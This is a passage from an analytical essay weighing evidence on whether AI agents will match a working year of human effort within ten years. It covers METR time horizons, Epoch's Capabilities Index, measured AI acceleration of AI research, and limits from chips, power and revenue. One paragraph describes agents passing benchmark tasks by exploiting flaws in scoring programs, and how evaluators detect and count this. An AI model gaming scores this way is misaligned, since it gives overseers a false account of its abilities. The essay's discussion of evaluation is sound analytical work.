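| 89 days | 20 months (early 2028) | 27 months (August 2028) |
| 4 months | 28 months (September 2028) | 37 months (June 2029) |
| 7 months | 49 months (June 2030) | 65 months (October 2031) |

Every date is well within ten years. Even if the horizon doubled only every 13 months, the 80% horizon would reach a working year in mid-2036. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) extends the trend in a similar way, excluding models with horizons above 16 hours and resampling the others 10,000 times to get a range of dates. It presents these dates as what happens if the trend continues, not as a forecast, and the range doesn't account for uncertainty about METR's choice of tasks.

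Extending the same line for the full ten years gives absurd results. With a doubling every seven months, the 50% horizon in May 2036 would be more than 1,100 working years. METR defines a task as work that can't simply be divided among people. No person has ever finished a task that long, so nobody could time it. The trend offers some evidence about when machines might do a year's work, but its later values have no testable meaning.

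### Noise, cheating and tidy tasks

The starting point of 16 hours is uncertain too. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, a thirteenfold range that amounts to 15 months of progress at four months per doubling. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so few tasks remained that could show the limit of its ability. Lee reports that METR's David Rein has publicly stressed how noisy the measurement is. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

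Results also depend on how METR counts cheating. An agent can sometimes pass a task without doing the work, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. METR looks for such runs with software and by hand, and several reviewers decide whether to change the score. Suppose an agent passes six out of ten 16-hour tasks but cheats on two of the six. Its success rate is 60% if those two passes count and 40% if they don't, so its 50% horizon is above 16 hours in the first case and below 16 hours in the second.

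Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that nobody has data for 95% or 99%. If Mythos Preview's horizons were exactly 16 hours at 50% and 3.1 hours at 80%, the logistic curve would put its 95% horizon at roughly half an hour and its 99% horizon at roughly four minutes. METR says that measuring the 99% horizon properly would require many more tasks, all very short. It expects horizons at high reliability to grow at a similar rate, because the 50% and 80% trends have been so alike.

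METR's tasks are tidier than most work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that they involve no cooperation or competition, that mistakes rarely carry a penalty, and that the agent seldom has to conserve a limited resource. He also considers the people METR timed a small and biased sample of its researchers' peers. METR concedes much of this. It has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests do. Its human times also come from people who are new to the project, as a freelancer would be, so someone who already knows the program might finish a "two-hour" task in far less time.

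Nearly all the tasks involve software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) uses less detailed data to look at other work, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. It finds similar exponential trends but very different horizons, and METR expects horizons across all paid work to differ by several orders of magnitude. A lower starting point would delay the result much less than slower growth would. If the horizon in some profession were a hundredth of the one for software, it would need 6.6 more doublings, or about 27 months at four months each.

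### Epoch's Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids some of these problems by combining results from many benchmarks into one score. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Epoch AI estimates that scores have risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's version of the index shows a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

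In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam reports a rule of thumb that, among the models METR has measured, a gain of about five points on the index goes with a doubling of the 80% horizon. Epoch AI's 14 points a year would then mean a doubling every 4.3 months, almost exactly METR's figure for the period since 2023. The agreement is partly circular because the rule comes from METR's own measurements, but it does show that the fast trend isn't confined to METR's tasks. Marcus adds that Mythos Preview is close to the existing trend on the ECI, so its high time horizon may not mean that progress suddenly sped up.

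### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

METR's study of Anthropic, which moved Lifland and colleagues' forecast so much, relied mainly on Anthropic's version of the ECI. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not explain the speedup. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, other causes alone would have raised it to 1.2 times the old pace. AI would then have multiplied that pace by about 1.7, the figure Lifland and colleagues used.

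The estimate depends on the analyst's choices. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 with different ways of analysing the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. That drop fits Naam's view that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. Their analysis and METR's don't necessarily conflict, since a company can spend more on staff and experiments without training its models on more compute.

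An important part of the evidence comes from unreleased models, which outsiders can't test. Zvi Mowshowitz acknowledges in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, based on public models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump at Mythos Preview and no other change of pace. METR's researchers could see the unreleased models' scores, but their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that many of METR's conclusions match his own and that publishing the details could help other companies go faster.

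Anthropic's employees report much larger gains. Users of its most capable internal model estimated, on average, that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated this as very weak evidence because people answered quick polls with little effort. METR (2026) had also criticized an earlier Anthropic survey in May for problems including its small sample and the way it framed the questions. Anthropic also says that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but that this almost certainly overstates the real gain.

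AI can make individuals twelve times faster while their company moves only twice as fast. Suppose AI speeds up 55% of the work on a new model by a factor of 12 and leaves the other 45%, such as waiting for experiments to finish, unchanged. The project then takes about half as long. Even if AI did the 55% instantly, the project would still take 45% of the original time, and any further gains would have to come from speeding up the remaining work.

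Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, thinks Anthropic has already passed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more cautious, finding it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed an early-warning threshold.

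Progress that keeps accelerating would shorten the wait far more than a constant speedup. If progress ran at twice its current speed throughout, the remaining wait would halve. But suppose one year's worth of progress takes 12 months, the next takes six, the next takes three, and so on. Any number of years' worth would then take no more than 24 months. Something would interrupt such a process, and the disagreement is about how soon.

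### Benchmark hours and real research

*Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's November update, gives the most detailed figures on how agents do in real research. It estimates that their success rate rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also depended heavily on the kind of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. Researchers said that most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra came from people.

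These results are much lower than expected from METR's benchmark. Naam calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The METR horizon estimated from the ECI would be 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. He also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than forecasters' trends predict.

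Part of the gap comes from different ways of counting human time. METR measures how long newcomers take, and Naam accepts that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. Correcting for the full tenfold difference would leave a roughly threefold gap at OpenAI, which is less than two doublings. Naam's point about the rate of growth is more serious for the ten-year claim.

OpenAI's four percentages allow a rough check. Fitting METR's kind of curve to them, with three hours or so as the middle of the shorter range and just under six as the middle of the longer one, gives this:

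| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time | Working year at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months | About 2030 |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months | About 2046 |

The 50% horizon has grown almost as fast as METR's trend, but the 80% horizon has hardly moved. The second row is fragile because it extends a curve through two points down to tasks far shorter than either. OpenAI also warns that employees may have given agents different tasks as the models improved, and harder tasks would make the agents look worse. Still, the table shows how much the date depends on reliability. METR expects the 50% and 80% horizons to keep growing together, as they have on its own tasks. If they don't in real work, agents could soon finish some year-long projects while remaining too unreliable to leave alone with a day's work.

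Another test compares the costs of AI agents and people. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, and 82 improvements have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR used the contest to find the budget below which an AI agent gets more improvement for the money than a person does. People spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Of the six models tested, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved real gains of about 1% and 1.5% with budgets of up to $10,000. Estimates of the break-even budget ranged from zero to $3,300. Agents were competitive for small improvements to a program that people had already optimised heavily, but not for larger ones. Both models are older than GPT-6 Astra.

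### Chips, power and money

Companies need more chips, electricity and money every year to keep these trends going. METR saw no evidence that algorithms, computing power or data would seriously limit Anthropic over the following 12 months. According to Infobae, METR changed its view of the possible obstacles several times during the study and has little confidence in this conclusion. The conclusion also covers only one of the ten years in question.

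AI companies' revenue helps pay for the chips. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate when he wrote in 2026. At that rate, an industry with $100 billion in yearly revenue would exceed the size of today's world economy, roughly $120 trillion, in about three and a half years. At the 2024 rate, it would take about six. Revenue growth therefore has to slow long before 2036, unless AI first makes the whole economy grow at an unprecedented rate.

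Electricity supply sets a similar limit. A company whose data centre draws one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, would need about 1,000 gigawatts after ten years if its demand doubled every year. That is roughly twice the average electricity use of the United States. More efficient chips would reduce the electricity needed, but factories for advanced chips take years to build.

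Agents are already expensive to run. At list prices, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October, or $600,000 over 250 working days. A tenth of researchers used about $23,000 or more a day. When OpenAI asked what they would give up to keep their agents for three months, the median answer was 40% of their team's staff. They may have overstated what they would give up because they don't pay for the agents themselves, but they evidently find them valuable.

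Some of the recent speed may also come from changes that companies can't repeat. They have moved more of their computing power into reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers. Once reinforcement learning uses a large share of the total computing power, it can grow only as fast as the total does. But better methods let companies get more from the same chips, and a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus believes such gains are a very large part of the current acceleration.

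Even if progress slowed gradually, the horizon could still reach a working year by 2036, since one doubling every 13 months would be enough. But if the 80% horizon doubled every four months until the end of 2027 and then stopped growing, it would end at about two working weeks, far short of a working year.

### Human time as a unit of measurement

These measures depend heavily on people. METR measures in hours of human work, and OpenAI sorts tasks by how long a person would need to do them. The ECI has its own units, but people chose and wrote the tasks in its benchmarks.

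The time people take on a task is a useful measure of its difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical re-analysis of METR's 228 tasks, found that the logarithm of this time predicts difficulty for AI fairly well overall, though less regularly between two and 30 minutes. This counts against the idea that machine minds are too alien for human standards to be informative. But METR chose tasks that software can score, mostly in programming. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* notes that AI still fails some simple puzzles about space and physics that people solve very quickly, as Moravec's paradox would suggest.

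OpenAI has proposed log-perplexity as a measure that needs no human completion times or test questions. It measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before the further training that turns it into an assistant, so lower is better. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that it hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Over the same period, the time horizon of OpenAI's models grew from four minutes to about six hours. Perplexity then improved a great deal up to GPT-6.2. However, the measure leaves out the effects of later training, and scores from different companies are hard to compare. Yudkowsky adds that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity.

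Someone who rejects all human standards can still accept a better perplexity score as progress, because it shows that one model predicts text better than another. But the score does not measure how close either model is to doing a translator's or an engineer's job. The evidence on that comes from how long people take to do work and from tasks that people set, so rejecting every human standard also means giving up most of the trend evidence for the ten-year date.
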